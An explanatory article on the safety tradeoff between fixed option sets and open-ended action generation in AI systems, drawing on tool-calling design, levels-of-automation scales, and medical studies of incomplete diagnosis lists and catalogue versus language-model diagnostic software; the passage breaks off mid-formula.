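# Fixed option sets and open-ended action generation as a safety tradeoff in AI design

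## What is the difference between a fixed option set and open-ended generation?

An option set is the collection of answers or actions that a person or an AI system can choose from at a given step. It is fixed if the designer writes it before use and the system cannot extend it, as with the menu of a telephone banking line or the tick-boxes on a hospital order form. In open-ended generation, the system composes its own answer or action, for example in free text or computer code. Many products combine the two, such as a chatbot that can write any sentence but can act on a customer's account in only six ways.

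The choice between them affects safety because they fail in different ways. A reviewer can check a finite list before release and remove the dangerous options, but the list is of little use in a case its writer did not foresee. Open-ended generation can produce the right answer in such a case, but it can also produce harmful answers that no one has reviewed.

An option set's coverage is the share of cases in which it contains a right option. Coverage limits how often a chooser who must pick from the list can be right. If a list covers 90% of cases and the chooser picks correctly in 80% of those, the chooser is right in 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, of all cases. Even a perfect chooser would be right in only 90% of cases and wrong in the rest. A chooser can avoid these wrong choices through abstention, which means declining to act or answer, or asking for clarification, because no available option is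 right. Some lists allow for this with an exit option, such as "none of these" or "ask a person". A designer can only estimate coverage from past cases, and the cases that arrive after release may differ.

### Two examples

The first example is the differential diagnosis, a clinician's list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. In *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* (Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues, 2021), 90 medical students each worked through six simulated patients with shortness of breath. Some students received a list of 17 possible diagnoses, which included the correct one for three of the six patients. The researchers warned them that the right answer might be missing and let them write down their own diagnoses.

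In the second example, an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by acting on other software, handles customer service for a payment company. A customer asks for a refund, but the agent's only tool transfers funds. *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to illustrate a tool that is useless for the request. A transfer is a new payment and does not reverse the old one, and it may be impossible to recall. The agent should therefore make no transfer and tell the customer, or a colleague, that it cannot issue refunds.

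### From one forced action to free code

An agent's action space is everything it is technically able to do in its environment. For a large language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots and agents, that space is open unless someone restricts it. The model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains that by default it can pick any token in its vocabulary at every step. Designers can narrow the choice by blocking tokens that would break a given format, for instance so that the model can produce only valid function names and parameters.

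An agent usually affects the world through tool calls, which are requests to run a predefined function with arguments that the agent fills in. Anthropic's *define tools* documentation gives the example of a weather tool with two arguments, a location and a unit. The location is open-ended, since the model writes it as free text, but the unit comes from a fixed option set of Celsius and Fahrenheit.

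With these parts in hand it is possible to lay out a scale from closed to open.

The most restrictive option set contains a single forced action. Anthropic's interface has a setting that makes the model call one named tool whatever the user has written. Another setting requires a tool call but lets the model choose which tool from the list. The default lets it call a tool or none, which amounts to an exit option. A more recent version of Anthropic's *define tools* lists four newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, that return an error when a developer tries to force a call. Even a forced call leaves some choice open, because the model still fills in the arguments.

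The short list comes next, such as the two temperature units, or a program in which the model's output decides only whether the software follows path A or path B. A catalogue is a longer list, such as a database of several hundred diseases that diagnostic software can rank but not add to. A reviewer can still read every entry, though it takes longer. Tools with free-text arguments are more open, and at the open end the agent writes and runs its own code. According to *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey of agent designs, agents' action spaces have grown from fixed function calls to executable programs and the operation of ordinary graphical interfaces.

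The step from a catalogue to free-text arguments is easy to overlook because the list of tools doesn't have to get longer. *Klear-AgentForge* (2025), a paper on training agents, defines the set of possible tool calls as all pairs (*f*, *args*), where *f* is one of a finite number of functions and *args* is any input that *f* accepts. The number of possible actions is therefore the total number of inputs that all the functions accept. If the weather tool accepted only 50 named cities, it would allow 150 calls, because each city could be combined with Celsius, Fahrenheit or no unit. A reviewer could check all 150, but if the location field accepts free text, the number of possible calls has no practical limit.

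Free text in a tool call is not always dangerous. A nonsensical city name gets an error message. The refund agent's transfer tool is a more serious case, since the recipient and the amount decide whether a call is harmless or ruinous. The risk is greatest when another program will execute the text as a command. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, part of a ranking of security risks in language-model software, describes an application that needs to write some output to a file. A tool that runs commands in the operating system's shell could do this, but it could also run any other shell command. OWASP recommends a tool that can only write files. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* gives makers of phone apps the same advice. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in the 2026 edition of the ranking, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection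 Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

The number of tools is a poor measure of how open a system is. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) compared agents that had eight predefined tools for working with files, the web and the shell with agents that had only the shell and a few auxiliary tools. A shell can read, write and search files by itself, so the second group could do almost as much as the first. But it lacked safeguards built into the file tools, such as a check that the agent had read a file before overwriting it.

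A fixed option set also allows many more behaviors when an agent can choose from it repeatedly. An agent with 20 tools that take no arguments has 20 possible actions at each step, but 3.2 million (20⁵) possible sequences over five steps. Checking each action before release can miss harmful sequences, because two actions that are harmless alone can do damage in combination.

### Who writes, who chooses and who can add

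Discussions of AI autonomy often treat three questions about an option set as one: who writes the options, who chooses among them, and who can add to them. The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020), for instance, describes an autonomous system as one that can formulate several courses of action and select one, which combines writing the options with choosing among them. The answers to the three questions can differ from case to case.

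| Setting | Who writes the options? | Who chooses? | Who can add one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exam | Examiner | Candidate | Nobody |
| Clinician with the list of 17 diagnoses | Researchers | Clinician | Clinician |
| Customer-service agent asked for a refund | Developer | AI model | Developer, but not during the conversation |
| Software that suggests diagnoses in free text | AI model | Clinician | AI model and clinician |
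| Agent that writes and runs code | AI model | AI model | AI model |

The clinician and the customer-service agent both choose from a list that somebody else wrote, but only the clinician can go beyond it. A clinician who thinks of a diagnosis beyond the seventeen listed can write it down, whereas the agent cannot give itself a refund tool and can at best abstain.

A model can also make many of the choices about which options to use without being able to create new ones. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) ranks agent designs by autonomy and describes what the human and the system control at each level. Even when an agent decides which functions to run, when, how and for how many rounds, the human determines which functions exist. The human loses that control only at the highest level, where the model creates and executes new code.

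Experimental evidence gives some reason to keep generating options separate from choosing among them. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* studied people working with an automated system on a control task, and varied who generated the options and who selected among them. When human and machine generated options jointly, performance was significantly worse than when either did so alone. Automating the selection lowered the operators' workload and improved their grasp of the situation, but raised performance only slightly. One laboratory task cannot establish how doctors or office workers would fare, but the result is evidence against the assumption that two sources of options are always better than one.

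### Levels of automation

The best-known scale for dividing work between people and computers is older than any of these systems. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, were concerned with underwater vehicles and mechanical arms that an operator steers from a distance, and they described ten degrees to which a computer might take over. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens restated the scale in 2000, in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*. In substance their version runs as follows:

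1. The computer offers no help, and the person decides and acts.
2. The computer offers a complete set of alternatives.
3. It narrows the set down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out that suggestion if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time for a veto and then acts.
7. It acts and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts and informs the person only on request.
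9. It acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person.
10. It decides everything and acts without regard to the person.

The 2000 paper also distinguished four kinds of work that a machine may do to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. For example, a bedside monitor can gather information almost entirely by itself without making any decisions.

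Steps 2 to 4 of the scale describe how many options reach the person, and the steps from 5 onward describe how much control the person keeps over the action. The scale does not measure whether the options came from a fixed list or the computer composed them, which is a separate dimension. The customer-service agent could work at step 5, with a clerk approving every transfer, or at step 7, with a report after each one, and in both cases it would have no way to issue a refund. An agent that writes its own code can also work at step 5 if a programmer approves each command. A person who approves actions may stop a bad one, but can supply a missing one only if they can also add to the list.

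Writers on AI agents have since drawn up their own scales, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) collects several of them. One names its levels after the user's role, such as collaborator, approver or, at the highest level, observer. These terms don't correspond exactly to the older scale. The "approver" has to step in only when the agent meets an obstacle it cannot resolve alone, whereas the user at step 5 of the older scale has to approve every action.

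### Errors in diagnosis and errors with machines

Much of the evidence on option sets comes from clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or recommendations, such as a warning about a drug allergy. The US FDA guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) also mentions order sets, which are prepared selections of tests and treatments for a clinician to choose from, and programs that propose a differential diagnosis. Clinical decision support therefore includes both fixed lists and suggestions that a model composes.

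A missed diagnosis is a condition that the patient has and the clinician fails to identify, as when a patient with a blood clot in the lung goes home with a diagnosis of anxiety. Kämmer and colleagues trace such misses largely to two causes. Either the clinician never considers the correct diagnosis, or the clinician settles on a wrong one before considering reasonable alternatives, which is called premature closure. For example, a doctor might hear wheezing and conclude that it is asthma without thinking of heart failure. In both cases the clinician's own option set was too small, which is the usual argument for providing a longer one.

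Software can also cause automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions. In an error of commission, the person follows wrong advice, as when a doctor who might have read a heart tracing correctly unaided accepts the software's misreading. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because the software gave no prompt, as when a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact because the prescribing software showed no warning. A list of diagnoses can lead to either error, because the doctor may accept a wrong entry that looks plausible or fail to consider a diagnosis that is not listed.

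## What happens when the right diagnosis is missing from a clinician's list?

Kämmer and colleagues deliberately left the right diagnosis off their list of 17 to find out whether an incomplete list just fails to help with the cases it doesn't cover, or makes clinicians do worse than they would with no list.

The 90 students were in the fourth year of a six-year course at a Berlin medical school. One actor played all six breathless patients in 30-second videos, with symptoms and make-up to suit each disease. After each video, the student could order any of 30 diagnostic tests on a computer, such as a chest X-ray or a recording of the heart sounds, and had to interpret the results. The student then typed a final diagnosis and rated their confidence in it from 10 to 100.

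A control group of 30 students did only this. Another 31 received a prompt to write down every diagnosis they considered and rank them before deciding. The remaining 29 received both the prompt and the list, which came in two versions. One version contained the right diagnoses for the first three cases but not for the last three, and the other did the reverse.

| | No list | Prompt only | List, right diagnosis missing | List, right diagnosis present |
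|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis correct | 49% | 53% | 43% | 75% |
| Right diagnosis in the student's own notes | (no notes) | 69% | 66% | 89% |
| Confidence (10 to 100) | 59 | 65 | 68 | 73 |
| Tests ordered, out of 30 | 24 | 22 | 23 | 23 |
| Minutes per case | 2:59 | 3:28 | 4:20 | 3:52 |

A list that included the right diagnosis raised accuracy by 26 percentage points compared with no list. An earlier study had found such a benefit only in difficult cases, but this experiment found it in easier ones too. When the list omitted the right diagnosis, accuracy was six points lower than with no list. Chance could easily explain that difference, since a gap at least this large would appear about 60% of the time if the incomplete list had no effect (p = 0.602). Adjusting for case difficulty reduced the estimated loss to three points, with a 95% confidence interval from a 15-point loss to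 a nine-point gain. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that an incomplete list does harm, though the loss could still be large enough to matter.

The control group is also an imperfect comparison because, unlike the students with a list, it did not have to write down and rank ideas. The prompt-only group did have to do this, and students whose list lacked the diagnosis were ten points less accurate than that group, or seven after adjustment. Only 29 students used a list, so this gap could also be due to chance.

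The prompt by itself achieved little. Students who received it listed fewer than four diagnoses per case, about as many as doctors in earlier studies considered without prompting. Chew, van Merrienboer and Durning (2017) found a similar result in *Investing in the use of a checklist during differential diagnoses consideration*, a study of 88 final-year students in Malaysia. Roughly half attended a two-hour tutorial on a checklist of general questions, including "What else could it be?". On a test of clinical reasoning two weeks later, their median score was 18.65 out of 30, not significantly different from the other students' 18.15. They were ahead in the first half of the test but lost the lead in the second, possibly because using the checklist took up their time. Clinicians given a general reminder still have to think of the alternatives that a list of diagnoses would supply.

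When the list given to Kämmer's students lacked the right diagnosis, 66% of their notes still contained it, almost the same share as in the prompt-only group, so the incomplete list apparently did not stop them from thinking of it. But they gave it as their final diagnosis in only 43% of cases, which means that in about 20 of the 87 unlisted cases a student wrote down the right diagnosis and then chose another. Assuming that every final diagnosis also appeared in the student's notes, students who had noted the right one went on to choose it about 65% of the time when it was missing from the list, 77% when they had only the prompt, and 84% when the list included it. These are rough figures from few cases, but they suggest that students gave less weight to a diagnosis they had thought of themselves than to one the researchers had listed.

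### Did the students stop looking too soon?

Premature closure, the obvious explanation when a clinician with an incomplete list gets a case wrong, does not seem to explain the errors here. It should have led the students with an incomplete list to order fewer tests or finish sooner. They ordered about as many tests as the control group (23 against 24), the tests were just as relevant judged by what experts had ordered for the same patients, and they spent 81 seconds longer on each case.

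They were still more confident in their answers, at 68 compared with 59. After adjustment, having a list raised confidence by about ten points whether or not it contained the right diagnosis, so the students' confidence did not indicate whether the right diagnosis was missing. Note-taking may explain part of the increase, since confidence was also somewhat higher in the prompt-only group, though not significantly.

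The finding on tests is weaker than it looks because the students could order each test with a click, and every group ordered at least 22 of the 30. In a hospital, tests cost money, take time and are sometimes unpleasant for the patient, so a doctor who feels sure has good reasons to stop. The students' added confidence didn't change their testing, but a similar gain might well lead doctors to order fewer tests.

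Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tried to observe premature closure directly in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*. They gave 58 medical students 12 written cases, some with a conspicuous but misleading detail, such as a history of prostate cancer in a man whose illness was cirrhosis of the liver. When the detail came at the beginning, average accuracy fell from 0.27 to 0.11, and students read faster, at 0.44 seconds per word instead of 0.49. When it came at the end, accuracy fell to 0.17, but reading time did not change significantly. The researchers interpret the faster reading as premature closure, though they accept that it could also reflect confirmation bias, in which people read on mainly to confirm their first idea. They had also told the students to work quickly and that first impressions are often correct, which may have enlarged the effect.

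Kämmer's students showed no premature closure by this measure, because they slowed down. Reading 17 entries and taking notes explains some of the delay, but not why the same students took 28 seconds longer when the right diagnosis was missing than when it was present, since they had the same list in both situations. Al Essa and colleagues had considered a rival theory, in which misleading information makes several diagnoses compete, which prolongs the decision. The Berlin students' delay fits that theory better than it fits premature closure.

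Clinicians can also misdiagnose a patient even when they ask as many questions as usual. Meyer, Filipovic and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, had 156 medical students examine a mannequin that simulated a heart attack and was voiced by a doctor. The "patient" told some students that his family doctor suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Without a suggested diagnosis, 92% of students recognised the heart attack, but only 27% did after the wrong suggestion. Qualified physicians did better, though their accuracy still fell from 95% to 65%. Students given the wrong suggestion asked a median of seven questions, the same as the control group, even though they had an extra minute.

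The wrong suggestion changed what the participants did. Of the physicians who had heard it, 52% ordered a blood test for clots, compared with 17% of the others. They were also far less likely to give nitroglycerine, a drug for heart pain. Students who asked what the pain felt like and where it spread were more likely to avoid the error, but students who knew that these are typical signs of a heart attack were no more likely to ask about them.

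A single wrong suggestion lowered students' accuracy by 65 points, while a list of 17 diagnoses that omitted the right one lowered accuracy by perhaps six. The two experiments differ too much for a direct comparison. The mannequin's illness was easy to recognise, which left plenty of room for accuracy to fall, and the suggestion came from a doctor who knew something about the patient. Still, Meyer's experiment gives reason to doubt that asking more questions or ordering more tests shows an open mind.

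### How often does premature closure contribute to missed diagnoses?

*Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005) examined 100 errors found through autopsies, quality reviews and voluntary reports. Ninety involved injury to the patient, and 33 patients died. Errors of thinking contributed to 74% of the cases and organisational problems, such as poor communication, to 65%. The most common cause was premature closure, which means no longer considering alternatives after reaching an initial diagnosis. Faulty or inadequate knowledge was uncommon, so most of these doctors probably knew of the disease they missed.

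Later estimates of how often premature closure contributes to diagnostic error vary widely. In a 2022 study by Watari, Tokuda and colleagues, *Cognitive Bias and Diagnostic Errors among Physicians in Japan*, 130 physicians described their most memorable diagnostic error. Of these, 58.5% named premature closure as a factor and 60% named anchoring, which is relying too heavily on first impressions. In *The Misdiagnosis Tracker*, groups of students analysing misdiagnoses attributed 65% of them to anchoring and premature closure. Premature closure played a smaller part in other studies. In *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology*, physicians misdiagnosed 52 of 111 simulated cases, but premature closure was the main cognitive error in only one of the five diseases. Meyer and colleagues cite an experiment with medical students in which 43% of diagnoses were wrong but premature closure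 occurred in only 10%.

Differences in method probably explain much of this spread. The Japanese physicians were recalling errors that had stayed with them, sometimes for decades, and they were about to attend a workshop on diagnostic reasoning. Their questionnaire gave them a fixed list of ten biases, and they attributed an average of three to each error, so the 58.5% is the share of errors in which premature closure was one suspected factor among several. Hindsight is also a problem, because almost any decision to stop investigating looks premature to a reviewer who knows the right diagnosis.

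Premature closure is clearly common, but nobody has a dependable figure for it. We also can't tell from the label whether a list would have helped. Seeing the right disease on a list could have helped a doctor who never thought of it, but a doctor who had already dismissed it may have needed a better reason to take it seriously.

### Why people neglect what a list omits

Psychologists studied incomplete lists long before anyone tested them on medical students. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment, first published in 1978, in which the list was a fault tree, a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes. The failure was a car that would not start. One group of 93 college students saw six named causes (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine trouble, and mischief such as vandalism) and a seventh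 branch for "all other problems". They estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

Two smaller groups saw trees from which the researchers had removed three of the six causes. The instructions warned them that the categories shown probably did not cover every possibility. If they had taken this warning fully into account, they would have assigned as many failures to "all other problems" as the students with the full tree had assigned to the three missing causes and "all other problems" combined.

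| Group | Causes removed | Share given to "all other problems" | Share expected from the full tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14% | 47% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 23% | 61% |
| 16 car mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 22% | 44% |

Students attributed most of the failures from the removed causes to the causes still listed. Those with the full tree blamed the battery for 26% of failures, but those with the first pruned tree blamed it for 43%. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start. The medical equivalent would be a doctor with a short list of dangerous conditions who underestimates the chance that anything is seriously wrong.

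The mechanics averaged about 15 years' experience, and Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. That seems a little harsh, because when the same three causes were removed, the students shifted about 16% of the missing failures to "all other problems" and the mechanics about 41%. The samples of mechanics were very small. But a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, although they still did not adjust completely. Experienced clinicians may likewise cope better with an incomplete list than students do.

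*Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three possible reasons why people neglect causes missing from a fault tree. The first, availability, is that unlisted causes are slower to come to mind. The second, ambiguity, is that people may think of a missing cause but file it under a listed branch. A driver might count a faulty ignition switch as an electrical problem, for example, and so blame the battery. The third, credibility, is that people assume the tree includes every important cause. The experiment found that availability was a broad threat to estimates of likelihood, and that ambiguity added to the problem in some circumstances.

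In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, including the psychologist Amos Tversky, found the same neglect among doctors. Fifty-nine hospital doctors at Stanford read about a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right side of her abdomen. Half estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had the same choices plus appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. All of them knew that the patient had only one condition and that the probabilities had to add up to 100%.

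Doctors given the short list assigned an average of 50% to "none of the above". Those given the long list assigned 69% to the same possibilities, which were divided between three extra diagnoses and "none of the above". Doctors with the short list also rated gastroenteritis almost twice as likely, at 31% instead of 16%. The doctors presumably all knew about appendicitis, but those with the short list gave it too little weight even though "none of the above" included it.

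This finding matters for exit options because people seem to underestimate how many possibilities "none of the above" covers. Adding it to an incomplete list makes the right answer possible but leaves it less prominent than the wrong ones.

Redelmeier's second experiment suggests that memory is only part of the explanation. In it, 52 physicians in Tel Aviv each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes for a 67-year-old man who had suffered a heart attack: dying in hospital, dying later but within a year, living between one and ten years, and living longer than ten years. One of these has to happen, so the four average estimates should have added up to about 100%, but they came to 164%. No physician could have forgotten that a patient may live for more or less than ten years. The physicians gave too much weight to the outcome they were asked about and too little to the others. Kämmer's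 students may have done something similar when they wrote down the right diagnosis and then chose a printed one.

Redelmeier and colleagues tested whether people simply give a high number to whatever they have to judge. They asked one group of medical students for the probability that the same man would survive his stay in hospital, and another group for the probability that he would die. The averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. The inflation disappeared when there were only two possible outcomes, since naming one makes the other obvious.

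The neglect also affects testing. In a final experiment, 148 medical students considered a woman with fever and a headache who had taken steroids for years to control lupus, an autoimmune disease. Every student read that many diagnoses were possible. When the text gave only sinusitis as an example, 20% recommended a brain scan. When it also named four more serious conditions that a scan could reveal, such as bleeding around the brain and an infection inside the skull, 32% did. This result is a reason for caution about Kämmer's finding that lists had no effect on testing.

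### How complete does a list have to be?

Kämmer's averages allow a rough calculation of when an incomplete list is better than none. Let *c* be the list's coverage. Clinicians who perform like the students would be right in 75% of the covered cases and 43% of the others, so their overall accuracy would be

0.75*c* + 0.43(1 − *c*) = 0.43 + 0.32*c*.

Expected accuracy with a list exceeds the 0.49 that students achieved without one when coverage (*c*) is greater than 0.06 / 0.32, or about 0.19. To exceed the prompt-only group's 0.53, coverage must be above about 0.31. In the experiment, coverage was 0.5, and the students with a list were right in 59% of cases overall.

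If all errors are equally bad, then even a poor list is worth having. Kämmer and colleagues doubt that lists help overall, because no practical list can include every relevant diagnosis and an incomplete one may do harm. But their own averages suggest a net benefit from any list that includes the right diagnosis for at least a third of patients. Their worry is better founded if the diseases missing from the list are much more dangerous than those on it.

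Suppose 100 patients arrive and the list includes the right diagnosis for 90 of them. Without a list, the students would diagnose 49% of each group correctly, or 44.1 of the 90 and 4.9 of the other ten. With the list, they would diagnose 67.5 and 4.3 correctly. That is 23.4 more correct diagnoses in the first group and 0.6 fewer in the second. The list would do more harm than good only if each additional miss were more than 39 times as bad as each miss it prevents.

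More generally, let a missed disease that is not on the list be *H* times as harmful as a missed disease that is. The list does worse than no list when

*H* > 0.26*c* / 0.06(1 − *c*),

where 0.26 is the gain in accuracy on listed diseases, 0.06 is the loss on unlisted ones, and the whole of 0.06(1 − *c*) is the divisor. At 50% coverage the threshold is only about 4. It rises to 17 at 80% coverage, 39 at 90% and 82 at 95%.

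*H* compares averages, so one lethal omission is not enough to raise it to 39 if most of the patients outside the list have minor complaints. *H* depends on how the writer chose the entries. A list of the most frequent causes of breathlessness could leave out rare emergencies, which would raise *H*. If the writer starts with the diseases that kill quickly, the omissions will tend to be milder, and *H* could fall below 1. The list would then reduce harm at any coverage above 19%.

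These thresholds rest on a small experiment, and the loss of 0.06 is the weakest part. The next table repeats the calculation with other values compatible with Kämmer's data.

| Assumption | Gain if listed | Loss if missing | Coverage needed for better accuracy | *H* at which a list with 90% coverage does net harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages, compared with no list | 0.26 | 0.06 | 19% | 39 |
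| Averages, compared with prompt only | 0.22 | 0.10 | 31% | 20 |
| Adjusted estimates, compared with no list | 0.23 | 0.03 | 12% | 69 |
| Same, with the loss at the bad end of its interval | 0.23 | 0.15 | 39% | 14 |
| Same, with gain and loss both at the bad end | 0.11 | 0.15 | 58% | 7 |
| Same, with the loss at the good end of its interval | 0.23 | none (gain of 0.09) | any | never |

The last two rows are unlikely extremes, and most of the answers relevant to a hospital fall between them. A list that covers 90% of patients improves accuracy in every row. Whether it also reduces harm depends on *H*, which nobody has measured, and on a threshold that could be about 7 or higher.

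The calculation counts only missed diagnoses. It leaves out the harm of treating a patient for a disease they don't have, and the extra time a list takes. Students with a list took about one minute longer per case, which could matter in an emergency department where other patients are waiting.

Practising doctors might produce quite different results. The simulated patients all had the same complaint and fairly typical symptoms, and many of the students' errors probably came from gaps in their knowledge. Experienced doctors would recognise more of these diseases unaided, so they would benefit less from seeing them on a list and perhaps be harmed less by their absence. Evidence from hospitals is scarce. *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors* (Abimanyi-Ochom, Bohingamu Mudiyanselage and colleagues, 2019), a review of methods that clinicians had tried with real patients, found 26 studies.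 One of them tested checklists for specific symptoms in an emergency department. It reported that the checklists helped by suggesting further diagnoses, but it had a sample of 15 and did not assign participants at random.

The formula's most serious weakness is that it keeps accuracy on unlisted diseases fixed as coverage changes. Kämmer's students had a list that was wrong half the time, a warning that it might be wrong, and no feedback on how good it was. A doctor whose list has contained the answer in nine of the last ten cases has good reason to trust it, and may search less hard for diagnoses that aren't on it. Automation bias poses a similar danger when the list comes from software. If trust in the list reduced accuracy on unlisted diseases from 43% to 20%, the threshold for *H* at 90% coverage would fall from 39 to about 8.

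## Do systems that generate diagnoses freely find more than systems with a fixed catalogue?

Kämmer's list had only 17 entries, and the students had to read all of them. A computer can compare a patient with thousands of diseases in seconds, so its list can include most of the diseases a doctor will see. Diagnostic programs have worked this way for decades. Language models, which now compete with them, have no list and write their own differential diagnoses.

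### How a catalogue-based system works

DXplain comes from a laboratory at Massachusetts General Hospital, which developed it in the 1980s. As Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues (2025), in *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model*, explain, its catalogue contains more than 2,680 disease profiles and 6,100 clinical findings, with hundreds of thousands of data points describing how they are related. A consultation has roughly four steps:

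1. The doctor translates the patient's symptoms, examination and test results into the program's own vocabulary. For a blood test this means entering "high" or "normal", since the program has no place for the exact figure.
2. The program compares these findings with every disease profile. A finding typical of a disease counts in its favour, and one that is unusual for it counts against.
3. If the findings are vague and fit many diseases equally well, the program puts common diseases ahead of rare ones.
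4. The doctor receives a ranked list, and can click on any disease to see which findings support it and which others would.

*A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) describes LIRICAL, a rare-disease program that uses likelihood ratios, which compare how often a finding occurs in people with and without a disease. Suppose one in 1,000 of a clinic's patients has the disease, and a finding occurs in 80% of people who have it and 2% of people who don't. The ratio is 80/2 = 40, so the finding raises the odds from 1:999 to 40:999, a probability of about 4%. A second, independent finding with the same ratio raises the probability to about 62%. The program repeats this calculation for every disease in its catalogue and sorts the results.

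Specialists can look up and correct the numbers stored in a fixed catalogue. But a disease with no profile in the catalogue gets no score, even if it would have fitted the patient well.

A language model accepts the doctor's notes as written. It names diseases based on patterns in its training text, and no table limits which ones it can name. It also has no table of weights that a specialist could inspect.

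### DXplain against two language models

In *Performance of Four Computer-Based Diagnostic Systems* (1994), Berner and colleagues tested DXplain and three similar programs on 105 difficult cases. The programs proposed the right diagnosis in 52% to 71% of them. Feldman and colleagues later compared DXplain with two language models, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, which they tested in early 2024. They used 36 difficult cases based on real patients. As far as they could tell, nobody had published these cases, so the models' training data is unlikely to have included them. Each system produced a ranked list of 25 diagnoses.

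| Right diagnosis listed | DXplain | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the top 25, without laboratory results | 56% | 42% | 39% |
| In the top 25, with laboratory results | 72% | 64% | 58% |
| In the top 5, with laboratory results | 39% | 36% | 22% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and with 36 cases only a large difference could have been. DXplain also had help from three doctors, who read each case and marked the findings, and from two of the researchers, who translated the findings into the program's vocabulary. The language models received the plain text. The researchers work at the laboratory that makes DXplain, although those who prepared the cases did not know the diagnoses.

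The three systems often missed different cases. Counting every version of each case, DXplain failed to list nine of the 36 diagnoses, and at least one language model listed six of those nine. DXplain listed seven of the 12 diagnoses that GPT-4 missed and nine of the 14 that Gemini missed. Together the three systems listed 33 of the 36. This combined total is higher partly because three lists of 25 can hold more diseases than one, but the language models clearly did not just repeat DXplain's answers and add a few.

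Both language models are now old. In *KlinikeBench* (2026), a test in which models also have to ask the right questions and use clinical tools, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 each reached the right diagnosis in 90.7% of cases. The average for 31 models was 73.6%. Results were much lower in *Hx2Dx* (2026), where the model must also take the patient's history. GLM 5.3 Flash did best, with a strictly correct diagnosis in 36.6% of encounters, followed by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 32.7% and GPT Luna 6 with 27.6%. The two tests used different cases and mostly different models, so the gap has no single obvious cause. Neither set of figures includes a catalogue program, so they can't show whether DXplain would still match newer language models.

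Scoring free text is also difficult. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, with optional reasoning settings turned off. Given all the facts of a case, every model got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time, according to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study. Yet the models often failed more than 80% of the questions about the differential diagnosis. The evaluators compared each answer with a preset list and gave credit only if it included every correct option and no incorrect one, so a model that named four of five expected diseases failed, as did one that named none. The 80% is therefore not the share of patients for whom the right diagnosis was missing.

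### Absent from the catalogue or ranked too low?

A catalogue program can miss a diagnosis because the disease is not in its catalogue, or because it ranks the disease too low for the doctor to see. All 36 of Feldman's diagnoses were in DXplain's catalogue, so its nine misses were all ranking failures. In several of these cases, the patient had a rare disease but only vague findings, such as fever and anaemia, and the program ranked common illnesses higher. The profile of cryoglobulinaemia, a disorder of blood proteins, lacked one of the patient's findings. In a case of aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery, the program gave too much weight to the pain's three-week duration.

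Let *c* be the share of cases whose disease is in the catalogue, and *r* the share of those cases in which the disease ranks high enough for the doctor to see it. The program then finds *cr* of all diagnoses, misses 1 − *c* because the disease is absent, and misses *c*(1 − *r*) because it ranks too low. With DXplain's 72% for *r* and an assumed 95% for *c*, the program would miss five diagnoses in 100 because the disease is absent and about 27 because it ranks too low. Absence would cause more misses than low ranking only if *c* fell below 1/(2 − *r*), or about 78%.

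Coverage is probably well above that for general medicine, but it may be far lower for rare diseases. Researchers have identified more than 10,000 rare diseases, several times the number of profiles in DXplain. *NSIDDx* (2026) searched several disease databases for the diagnoses from 3,562 published reports of unusual cases and found exact name matches for only about 700. This understates coverage, since a database may list a disease under another name.

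A diagnosis that is in the catalogue but ranked too low can also become unavailable when one program passes a shortlist to another. In *CausalOdyssey* (2026), a catalogue search selects 30 candidate diseases, and a language model reorders them but does not generate diagnoses freely. For 340 patients, 30% of the total, the right diagnosis was not among the 30, so the language model could not choose it. LIRICAL, which searches differently, included the right diagnosis in its own top 30 for 183 of those patients. A better search of the existing catalogues could therefore have avoided more than half of these omissions.

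A doctor looking at a ranked list can't easily tell which failure has occurred, because the right disease is missing from view in both cases. The program's scores may help. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, write the score of disease *d* for patient *x* as

*s*(*d*, *x*) = *b*(*x*) + *r*(*d*, *x*),

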